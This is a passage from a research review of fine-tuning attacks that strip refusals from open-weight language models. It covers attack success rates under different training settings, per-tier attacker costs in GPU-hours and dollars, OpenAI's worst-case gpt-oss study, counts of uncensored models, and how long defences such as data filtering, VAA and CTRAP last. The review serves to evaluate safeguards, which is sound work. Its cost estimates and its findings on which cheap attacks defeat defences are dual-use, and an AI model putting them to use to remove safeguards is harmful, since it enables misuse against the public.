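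In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argued that poor training choices cause much of the damage to safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat at learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and batch sizes from 16 to 256, accumulating gradients over 1 to 20 batches before each update. Where gentler settings slowed learning, they trained for more epochs. They measured safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers (the term is standard even when there is no attack). They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, on which another language model grades answers from 1 to 10.

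On Dolly, the best settings lowered the attack success rate from 15.96% under standard fine-tuning to 4.62% and raised the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, they lowered the attack success rate from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67. Kim and colleagues also revisited a finding by Qi, Zeng and colleagues that the number of epochs matters little. They agree that this holds at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, where the damage happens early and persists. At $2 \times 10^{-5}$, they report that the attack success rate fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with similar or better usefulness. Testing different numbers of epochs at only one high learning rate can therefore be misleading about the effect of training length.

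The amount of damage that good settings prevent depends on the test. The figures above come from plain harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the harmful request, the best settings lowered the rate only from 57.5% to 48.9% for the Llama model and from 83.1% to 66.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. Kim and colleagues don't give WildJailbreak results for the models before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 48.9% and 66.7% fine-tuning caused.

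Some of the gentler settings are also milder than those developers ordinarily use. For Llama-3.2-1B, the learning rates in the sweep ran from $2 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, so even the highest was a tenth of TRL's default. Developers could use such rates, but few would reach them by making small changes to the defaults.

The choice of data had an even larger effect than the settings. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama-2 model on another instruction dataset, ORCA, they measured an attack success rate of 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. An experiment that sweeps the learning rate on one dataset can therefore miss most of the variation among developers.

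LoRA also did less damage than full fine-tuning. On Dolly, the attack success rate was 3.72% with LoRA, compared with 15.96% for standard full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's smaller changes to the model. If they kept the full fine-tuning learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for LoRA, undertraining could also explain part of the difference.

### Is some damage unavoidable?

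Other researchers think that poor settings don't fully explain safety loss. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, describe the loss as inevitable and repeatedly found in experiments, and derive theoretical limits on the trade-off. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) offers a mechanism, finding that the gradient for the new task conflicts with the gradient for preserving safety.

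A short calculation shows what this conflict would mean for the learning rate. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the task loss and $g_s$ the gradient of a safety loss, which is high when the model answers harmful requests. A small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the two losses by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{task}} \approx -\eta\,\lVert g_t \rVert^2, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{safety}} \approx -\eta\, g_s \cdot g_t$$

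If the gradients point in partly opposite directions, $g_s \cdot g_t$ is negative and the safety loss rises. The safety damage per unit of task progress is $-g_s \cdot g_t / \lVert g_t \rVert^2$, which doesn't depend on the learning rate $\eta$. A developer who lowered $\eta$ and trained for longer would therefore lose just as much safety by the time the model learned the task.

But Kim and colleagues found that gentler training often did help, so gradient conflict can't be the whole explanation. Large steps and small batches also move the weights in directions mostly unrelated to the task, and safeguards seem to be more sensitive to this than general ability. When they added random noise to the weights, the model's safety had disappeared at a noise level of 0.004, while its usefulness was declining only slowly. Both explanations can hold if gradient conflict causes some damage at any learning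 rate, and large steps and small batches add more.

### Damage from very small datasets

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) suggests that using a small dataset does not prevent fine-tuning from making a model less safe. Full fine-tuning of a Llama 3 model on 100 examples from Alpaca raised the attack success rate to 75.4%. Two versions with further safety training answered no harmful requests before the same fine-tuning, but their attack success rates rose to 85.7% and 59.6% after it. The pattern also held with the Dolly dataset and with Qwen2.5.

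This rate is several times what Kim and colleagues found after training on thousands of examples. The models differ, and the training settings may too, so the comparison can't establish that training on less data does more damage. Still, it means an experimenter can't assume that damage grows steadily with dataset size and test only the largest dataset. Including a run on 100 examples also takes little compute, since it would last just 39 steps with TRL's defaults on one GPU.

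How the researchers chose the 100 examples affects whom the experiment represents. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that searched benign datasets for examples resembling harmful ones in the model's internal representations or gradients, and found that training on the selected examples degraded safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that benign examples can pass filters designed to catch toxic text. A deliberately selected set is therefore a good model of a malicious customer trying to get past a provider's screening. Ordinary developers don't select data this way, so a random sample or a complete task dataset represents them better.

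### Whether developers discard the most damaging settings

One reasonable argument for leaving the most damaging learning rates out of a benign range is that a rate high enough to wreck the safeguards may also make the model worse at the developer's task. The developer would then notice, discard the model and try a lower rate. This must be true at the extreme, since nobody would knowingly deploy the Llama models that failed in Baseten's sweep.

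Gloaguen and colleagues' results allow a test at less extreme settings. They fine-tuned unmodified Llama models as well as the sabotaged ones, and measured harmful answers and performance on a benchmark related to each dataset. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data and task benchmark | 1B: task score | 1B: harmful answers | 3B: task score | 3B: harmful answers |
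|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, TruthfulQA | 30.2 → 33.0 | 13.9 → 10.6 | 33.5 → 35.5 | 4.4 → 11.0 |
| CodeAlpaca, HumanEval | 36.0 → 16.5 | 13.9 → 32.6 | 56.7 → 34.8 | 4.4 → 42.7 |
| OpenMathInstruct, GSM8K | 36.7 → 41.4 | 13.9 → 19.8 | 68.5 → 66.1 | 4.4 → 24.2 |
| PubMedQA, its own test set | 60.0 → 64.0 | 13.9 → 8.8 | 73.8 → 71.4 | 4.4 → 22.5 |

The programming runs reduced safety the most and also had the largest drops in score on their own task, as the argument implies. If a developer keeps only models whose task score improves, the worst attack success rate falls from 32.6% to 19.8% for the smaller model and from 42.7% to 11.0% for the larger one. This selection removes much of the danger here, but the models that pass can still be less safe than the originals.

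Eight results is a small sample, and some of the benchmarks only loosely match their datasets. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, which isn't really what Alpaca teaches. Also, a developer who rejected the programming model would train another at different settings, and the table doesn't show how safe the new model would be.

The table also gives reason to doubt the settings. Across all four models that Gloaguen and colleagues checked, including two they had instruction-tuned themselves, the task score fell in nine of 16 cases. They present the changed scores as evidence that their configuration is realistic. The changes do show that training altered the models, but a developer who measured the task score would probably not have stopped at these settings.

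Many developers may not measure it. By default, TRL doesn't evaluate the model during training and keeps the last version instead of the best one. A developer who does evaluate may look only at the loss. Hugging Face's built-in search tries 100 configurations by default and picks the one with the lowest evaluation loss unless the developer supplies another measure. Gloaguen and colleagues report that the loss converged consistently in their runs, so a developer who watched only the training loss might have kept all eight models, including the programming model that answered 42.7% of harmful requests.

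Even a developer who measures performance carefully can end up with the less safe model. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, choosing the model with the higher MT-Bench score would have selected the safer model on Dolly but the less safe one on Alpaca. The researchers also fine-tuned on ten examples that train a model to be absolutely obedient. The attack success rate was 45.77% with standard settings and 0% with the best settings, but the MT-Bench score was 3.03 both times, so a developer comparing scores would have had no reason to prefer the safe model.

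The measure a developer uses can determine which model they choose. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, on Dolly and compared standard settings with the best settings, which were safer. With the safer settings, all three models did better on TruthfulQA but worse on complex, harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. Qwen's score on those prompts fell from 88.6% to 80.0%. A developer whose users complain about unnecessary refusals would understandably tend to choose the less safe model.

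Task performance can also be less sensitive than safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the 100 Alpaca examples that made refusals collapse did much less harm to the model's ability to answer science questions and its knowledge of news articles. Together with the noise experiment, this suggests that there is often a band of settings where the model still works well but its safeguards are already weak. Self-selection removes the settings above that band and leaves the band itself in the range.

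To find out how a developer's choice of model affects safety, an experimenter can run the sweep, pick a model by task score or validation loss without looking at safety, and only then measure how many harmful requests it answers. Kim and colleagues' best settings show what a developer could achieve with a safety test. For developers without one, it is more relevant to report the safety of the model they would have picked and of the least safe model with a similar task score, since a different random seed could easily have led them to pick that model instead.

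## What fine-tuning costs someone who holds the weights

An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can train for as long as they can afford, so cost has to set the realistic upper limit on training in experiments that simulate this attacker. GPU rental is the easiest cost to estimate, but it is often not the largest.

### The computation in one run

A standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

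$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and $D$ is the number of training tokens, counting each one again in every epoch. The six comes from what happens to each token. Running the model forwards uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards to compute the gradient takes about twice as many, which makes four more. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, such as the comparisons between tokens that become expensive with very long texts.

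O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, attacked a 6.9-billion-parameter model with up to 300 million tokens, which makes a useful worked example. The formula gives

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^8) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. The H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, has a theoretical peak of about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second at the precision normally used for training, but real training programs reach only part of that. At $3 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, about 30% of the peak, the run takes 41,400 seconds, or 11.5 hours on one GPU.

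This is probably a little pessimistic for a skilled team. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained the model on 550 billion tokens, which took about 15,632 GPU-hours. The attack uses 300 million tokens, about 0.05% as many, which would take about 8.5 GPU-hours at the same speed. An attacker with badly configured software might need 20 GPU-hours instead. Errors of this size matter little, because the amount of training in published experiments varies by a factor of thousands.

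Compute grows in proportion to model size and the number of training tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same 300 million tokens takes $1.26 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or about 117 GPU-hours.

LoRA needs roughly two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, even though it trains only a tiny number of weights. The program still runs every token forwards through the frozen weights and passes the gradient back through them. It only skips computing gradients for the frozen weights themselves, which takes about two of the six operations per weight per token in full fine-tuning. LoRA's larger saving is in memory.

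### The rental bill

In November 2026, the cloud company Nebius listed an H100 at $4.50 per hour on demand (*AI Cloud pricing*). Preemptible GPUs, which the company can take back during a run, started at $0.79 per hour. The lower price is realistic for a patient attacker, who can save the model regularly and restart after an interruption.

The table gives the cost of training on 300 million tokens at these two prices and at the March 2026 average in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which tracks prices across many rental companies.

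| Price per H100-hour | 6.9 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| $0.79 (Nebius, preemptible, lowest price) | $9 | $92 |
| $2.80 (SemiAnalysis average, March 2026) | $32 | $327 |
| $4.50 (Nebius, on demand) | $52 | $525 |

For comparison, fine-tuning on 300 million tokens through Microsoft's hosted service would cost at least $510 at the lowest advertised price, though the model would be different and probably much larger.

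Rental prices rise and fall. The SemiAnalysis average fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023, when the smaller run would have cost $76, to about $2.80 by late 2025. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026. A researcher who states an attacker's budget in dollars should therefore also give the date and the GPU-hours.

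Rental GPUs sometimes sell out. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. Someone who needs one GPU for a night can wait or use an older GPU, but a shortage like that is a more serious obstacle for an organisation that needs a hundred GPUs for three months and has no contract.

### When other costs exceed the compute bill

#### Memory

Full fine-tuning with Adam typically takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for the optimizer's running averages. A 6.9-billion-parameter model needs about 110 gigabytes, but an H100 has only 80. The attacker can use LoRA on one GPU or rent two for half as long, which costs about the same as renting one for the full time. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 gigabytes, more than the 640 in a standard server with eight H100s.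 With LoRA, the main requirement is 140 gigabytes for the frozen weights, which fit easily on that server.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) published software for measuring how dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards. They estimate that it can fine-tune models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one eight-GPU server. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would take up 600 gigabytes, so they presumably mean fine-tuning with LoRA. The software can't spread training over several servers, so it can't fine-tune the largest open models. An attacker could write software that does, but would then be limited more by engineering skill than by the cost of renting servers.

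Memory costs more than computation when the model is large and the run is short. Suppose an attacker trains a 70-billion-parameter model for ten epochs on 50 examples of 500 tokens each. The computation takes about six minutes of GPU time and costs less than 50 cents. But renting an eight-GPU server for four hours to load the model, fix errors and test the result costs $144.

The gap is wider still for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. $N$ in the formula is then the number of weights used per token, but memory has to hold all the weights. A model with 120 billion parameters that uses five billion per token would need less computation than the 6.9-billion-parameter model above but about 17 times as much memory for its weights.

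#### Data

The work needed to prepare data depends on whether the attacker wants to remove refusals or add knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. If a person took ten minutes to write each pair, the dataset would take 8.5 hours, far more than the few minutes of GPU time needed to train on it. Preparing data is most of the work for whoever writes the first such dataset, but it takes almost no time for anyone who can download an existing one.

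Adding knowledge takes far more text. At 10,000 tokens per paper, 300 million tokens equal 30,000 scientific papers. Collecting and cleaning that many papers on one subject would probably cost more in working time than the $52 of computation, even for someone who writes the collection software quickly. Training on a smaller collection for several epochs is cheaper, but each pass adds less new information.

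Expert data is the most expensive kind. OpenAI built a test of whether models can find mistakes in 52 laboratory procedures. It recruited people with doctorates to write out procedures they had used, and had 12 experts answer the questions as a baseline. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, half an hour costs about as much as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens.

#### Failed runs

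If each attempt works with probability 0.2, an attacker pays for five on average, four of them failures. A 28-run sweep like Baseten's, with every run at full length, would cost about $1,450 for the smaller model and $14,700 for the larger one. An attacker can spend less by searching with short runs and paying for a long run only at the most promising settings. This works less well against a defence that fails only late in training, because the short runs all look equally unsuccessful.

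#### Skill

Skill is hard to price because an attacker who already has it may not count it as a cost. It matters most when ordinary fine-tuning code doesn't work, for example because the model needs several servers or the attacker wants to use reinforcement learning. For supervised fine-tuning of a small model, an attacker can rely mostly on free libraries and published examples. A beginner might spend a weekend getting a first run to finish, and at almost any wage that time is worth more than the GPU time.

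### Three tiers of attacker

These costs suggest three rough tiers: a hobbyist with $100, a small group with $6,000 and an organisation with at least $1 million. The table converts each budget into training tokens, assuming all of it is spent on a single run at $4.50 per GPU-hour.

| Budget | H100-hours | Tokens, 6.9 billion parameters | Tokens, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 22 | 580 million | 57 million |
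| $6,000 | 1,333 | 35 billion | 3.4 billion |
| $1 million | 222,000 | 5.8 trillion | 570 billion |

The hobbyist rents one GPU, uses LoRA and relies on data published by others. Even $100 would pay for training a small model on more than 300 million tokens, or for about a hundred runs of the length that Zloczower and colleagues used, if their examples averaged 200 tokens. A limit of a few hundred steps is therefore too low if the reason for it is that "attackers have limited compute". The hobbyist lacks specialised data, a way to train very large models and perhaps the patience to find out why a run failed.

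The small group includes someone who has trained models before. For about $6,000, it can rent an eight-GPU server for a week, which is enough for 11 runs of 300 million tokens on a 70-billion-parameter model, or more than a hundred on the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Dombrowski and colleagues' software fairly represents what this group can do. It includes an automatic search over training settings, which the researchers added because small changes in settings had broken supposedly resistant safeguards in earlier work.

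Attackers also gain more from removing the safeguards of larger models. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied a model's accuracy on weapons-related questions by the share of dangerous requests it answered, and compared the result before and after removing safeguards. The difference grew with model size. An attacker may therefore gain more from the $525 run than from ten $52 runs, and an experimenter who tests only small models could underestimate the harm even if the training budget is right.

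An organisation in the top tier has machine-learning engineers, subject experts and enough money for long runs. A million dollars buys about 14 times the GPU-hours that O'Brien and colleagues needed to pretrain their model. The token counts in the table are mostly theoretical for this attacker, because no one has 5.8 trillion tokens of text about a narrow dangerous subject. The organisation is more likely to spend the money on reinforcement learning, which costs more than $6ND$ suggests because the attacker also has to pay for generating the model's answers and for any tools the model uses.

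### OpenAI's worst-case study

The most detailed public test of the top tier comes from OpenAI. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a near-final version of the company's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release, to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had strong reinforcement-learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a budget of, for example, seven figures in GPU-hours. This assumed budget is not a figure for what OpenAI spent on the experiment.

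The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. With mild tuning, refusals fell to near 0% and the model's score on a difficult science benchmark held steady, so the attack would satisfy a capability constraint.

For biology, they then trained the larger gpt-oss model to use a web browser while answering questions. The data included public biology questions, OpenAI's internal datasets and a synthetic set for teaching the model to find errors in laboratory procedures, the skill on which it was furthest behind experts. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably lacks the expertise to build some of this data.

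The model improved substantially on many of the biology tests. On long-form questions about biological threats, where it had scored zero because it always refused, it rose above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. It remained below experts at debugging procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level, on one internal test and lower on the others. In outside tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an earlier open model, with browsing.

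The large budget barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking-competition challenges, and its score on harder professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. It solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and two methods of having the model try repeatedly and choose an answer added at most four percentage points.

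Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. Neither helped in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused the test questions and rarely found anything useful online. An attacker with less money can also remove refusals and connect a model to a search tool, so the seven-figure attacker's advantage over the $6,000 group may be smaller than the ratio of their budgets suggests, at least for a model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning.

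Wallace and colleagues say, however, that they may have fallen short of the worst case because their datasets were small and incomplete (with no examples of previously unknown real-world software flaws, for instance), their tools were basic, and they did no further pretraining on dangerous subjects. They also didn't apply the same training to the other open models, so the comparison probably understates how dangerous those models could become. OpenAI used the results in deciding to release gpt-oss, and an outside team with the same resources might have pushed harder. The study is good evidence that one expensive attack on one model had limited benefits, but it can't show that a bigger or better-supplied attack would have had none.

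### What people do in practice

People who remove refusals from open models often publish the results, which gives some evidence about the lower tiers. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted these models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals from at least 1,055 producers, and 8,164 compressed copies of them, mostly made by other accounts. An AI classifier sorted the entries, so the counts are approximate.

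Most producers look like hobbyists. Of all producers, 61% had published only one such model, and 41% of the entries had between three and eight billion parameters. Models of that size are very cheap to train, but they also run on a home computer, so the preference may have more to do with using the models than with making them. People don't usually upload their failures, so the data don't show whether a published model took one run or fifty.

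*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that an attacker can remove refusals without fine-tuning, even from models hardened against it. Resistance to fine-tuning is therefore only part of what determines how much effort an attacker needs.

The 10a Labs figures suggest that lack of skill has been a bigger obstacle than lack of computing power. Before November 2025, producers published about 89 original models per month. Then a free tool let people run one of the methods that need no fine-tuning with a single command, and producers published an average of about 338 per month over the next four and a half months. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Meanwhile, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

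The tool can't explain the whole increase, though. It accounted for just over half of new originals in early 2026, so other methods would have produced roughly 150 per month, well above the earlier average. New base models probably contributed. And since the tool doesn't fine-tune, its popularity is only indirect evidence of how much a lack of skill holds back people who want to fine-tune.

Because these copies exist, someone who wants a model without refusals can usually download one without paying for training or knowing any machine learning. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 per month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 per month in late 2025. The growth began before the tool appeared, and 10a Labs links it to easier ways of installing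 the models.

An experimenter who wants to know whether a safeguard will keep refusals in place for ordinary misusers should therefore test it against the budget of the most capable person likely to publish a modified model. The misusers' own budgets matter much less, because they may never train anything. The publisher could well be in the middle tier. One commercial AI service commissioned a 24-billion-parameter model with reduced refusals from a well-known producer, and other accounts made 73 copies of it. However, an organisation that paid for expert data to train a specialised model for weapons or intrusion would have good reasons to keep it private.

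### The European Commission's one-third guideline

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies another company's model, for example by fine-tuning it, as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is indicative and doesn't settle every case.

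For the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained, a third would be about 183 billion tokens. Training on that many would take around 7,000 GPU-hours and cost $32,000 at $4.50 per hour. The 300-million-token attack uses about one six-hundredth as many tokens. This comparison is only an illustration, because the model's total training compute, about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, is below the $10^{23}$ at which the Commission starts presuming that a model is general-purpose.

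A modifier who doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold. This is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models that the law classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models. Renting enough H100s to reach these thresholds would cost about $14 million and $140,000. At this price, any seven-figure budget would keep even the adversary in OpenAI's study under the higher threshold.

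The European Commission (2025) acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls outside it. The Commission reasons that a modification this large can be expected to significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That is plausible, but small modifications can matter too. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals with 51 examples, using a negligible share of the original compute, and the resulting models were considerably more dangerous by their measure.

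So the guideline doesn't help much in setting a sweep range. An experimenter can't treat training below the one-third threshold as minor, and an attack at the threshold would need far more specialised text than most attackers could collect. The rule also determines who must document a model placed on the European market, so it is unlikely to affect someone training one in secret.

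## Experiments that vary how long and on how much data an attacker trains

An attacker with $100 can buy more training than almost any published attack has used. Most researchers stopped their attacks early, so until recently there was little evidence on how the extra training would affect a safeguard.

### How long earlier attacks lasted

O'Brien and colleagues collected the attack budgets of ten earlier studies that fine-tuned models of at least a billion parameters to bring out dual-use biology knowledge. The table lists the largest numbers each study reported, ordered by optimizer steps, with O'Brien and colleagues' own attack at the bottom. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

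| Study | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 2.1 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 | 3 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 | 8 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 | 10 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 | 1.2 |
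| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 | 1.3 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 | 8 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 | 10 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 2 |

The studies rank differently from column to column. Łucki and colleagues took three times as many steps as Qi and colleagues but processed less than a twentieth as many examples, because each of their batches contained only one example. O'Brien and colleagues took ten times as many steps as Qi and colleagues, but processed only 2.5 times as many examples and used only 1.6 times as many distinct examples.

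Even the numbers within one column are hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the studies used different models, texts, context lengths and other settings, so the amount of text per example varies. O'Brien and colleagues also recorded the maximum for each column separately, so a row can combine numbers from different runs. If it does, the number of examples processed could be too high, and the number of passes too high or too low.

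The table also gives the full length of each run, which can be much longer than the attack needed. Qi and colleagues' 1,000 steps, for example, don't show that any safeguard lasted that long. The table has no column for the learning rate, which can matter as much as the number of steps.

### A 10,000-step attack on models that lack the knowledge

As a safeguard, O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest. The stricter of their two filters dropped documents containing several terms from a list of technical vocabulary, which made up about 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. Fine-tuning can quickly restore knowledge that a model has been trained not to reveal, but these models lack the knowledge, so an attacker has to teach it to them.

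The attack trained each model for two epochs on 24,453 documents about related biology, or 305 million tokens in total, at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The researchers ran it four times on each model, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge used as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. They also made a version without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test.

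They report that the filtered models resisted the attack for all 10,000 steps, over ten times as much training as existing defences added after pretraining could withstand. However, the test has limited room to show a recovery, because the scores were close before any attack. On the 868 harder questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strictly filtered one 34.7%, compared with 25% for guessing.

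A second experiment helps to show whether a model lacks knowledge or a defence is only suppressing it. The researchers fine-tuned the same models in the same way on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, quickly stopped working. The articles could hardly have taught the model the answers, so it must still have contained that knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change.

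Filtering seems to work less well against unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of which had been pretrained on data without toxic and harmful text. After up to 1,218 steps of training on harmful answers, versions of the filtered model were on average only slightly more resistant than versions of the other model. The researchers suggest that complying with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from very little data. A 10,000-step result for missing biology knowledge is therefore weak evidence of how long refusals would last.

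The 10,000-step figure may also overstate the safeguard's strength. O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate for both full fine-tuning and LoRA, but Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. If the LoRA runs learned too slowly, averaging them with the full fine-tuning runs made the safeguard look stronger than it is.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later got a very different result with the strictly filtered model. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, they attacked it at two learning rates and counted the steps until it scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio. At $10^{-5}$, it had reached only 47.6% when the run ended after 510 steps. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$, it passed 60% after about 126 steps, which is higher than the 52.8% the unfiltered model scores on the full test without an attack.

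The model's starting score of 40.8% suggests that Rosati and colleagues used the full test, including the questions a model can guess. But learning to answer every guessable question and no others would have brought the score to about 55%, so guessing probably isn't the whole explanation. The two attacks may also have trained on different text. Until someone repeats both with the same text and questions, the 10,000-step result is best read as applying to one attack, and the filtered models may be much easier to attack in other ways.

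O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a large budget, because an attacker can easily run a few thousand more. They expect the need for good data to limit attackers more, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. How much effort a dangerous dataset would take to build, and how well it would work, is still unknown.

### Harmfulness over three epochs

Zloczower and colleagues tested refusals and measured harmfulness repeatedly during each attack. They applied six published defences to four open models of seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They then used LoRA to train each defended model, and an undefended copy, on 9,000 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Each run lasted 3,375 steps at a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$.

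At 21 points in each run, they had the model answer 1,000 harmful requests it had not trained on. Another model gave each answer a StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 according to how fully and usefully the answer fulfils the request. They also measured capability with 600 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and reasoning.

Fine-tuning made the model more harmful in all 72 defended runs. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. After three epochs on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model scored 0.528, so training had removed nearly all the benefit of the defences.

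In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training tokens as in the undefended model. Many of these defences therefore did little to delay the rise, even early in training, and a one-epoch test would have shown this. The longer runs are more useful for showing the final level of harmfulness.

The exception was Zephyr trained with VAA, whose harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates. VAA trains a model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly, with extra emphasis on the safety examples that the model is most likely to forget. But VAA had already lowered Zephyr's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, and capability was 0.378 after the attack at the highest learning rate. StrongREJECT scores depend on how useful the answers are, so the low harmfulness could partly be due to the model's reduced ability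 to answer any question.

In other runs, the attack made the model more harmful but less capable. The table gives three examples at the highest learning rate.

| Model and defence | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | peak 0.363, end 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |

Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's internal activations, and CTRAP aims to make a model collapse if somebody trains it on harmful data. The attack on Vaccine clearly succeeded, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. The Zephyr model with CTRAP lost some capability, so whether this attack succeeded depends on where the experimenter sets the capability constraint. The Qwen3 model ended up scoring close to random guessing, so it would be of little use to an attacker. Its harmfulness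 also fell after peaking, so an attacker could do better by stopping early.

The early measurements need careful reading. The learning rate rose from zero to its peak over the first 337 steps, and 15 of the 21 measurements fall in that period. With a linear warmup of $W$ steps, the learning rates over the first $s$ steps add up to about

$$\eta_{\text{peak}} \times \frac{s^2}{2W}$$

By step 104, the learning rates sum to $104^2 / 674 \approx 16$ times the peak rate. The weights could have moved about as far as in 16 steps at the peak rate, so a model that still refuses at that point hasn't withstood the equivalent of 104 steps at that rate. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a shorter schedule might need fewer steps.

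The researchers also state other limits. Each run used a single random seed, and all of them used the same dataset and training objective. They tested only six of the 15 defences in their survey, and chose the settings for four of them partly with the same questions they later used to measure capability. After the first epoch the attack only repeats examples, so the study varies the length of training much more than the amount of data. The highest learning rate is only a tenth of the best LoRA rate in Baseten's sweep. VAA might have failed on Zephyr at a higher rate or with more data.

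### Why a defence may not outlast the attack it simulates

Zloczower and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause, which is that each defence prepares the model for a limited attack. The clearest case is a defence that simulates an attack during its own training. In simplified form, it minimises

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

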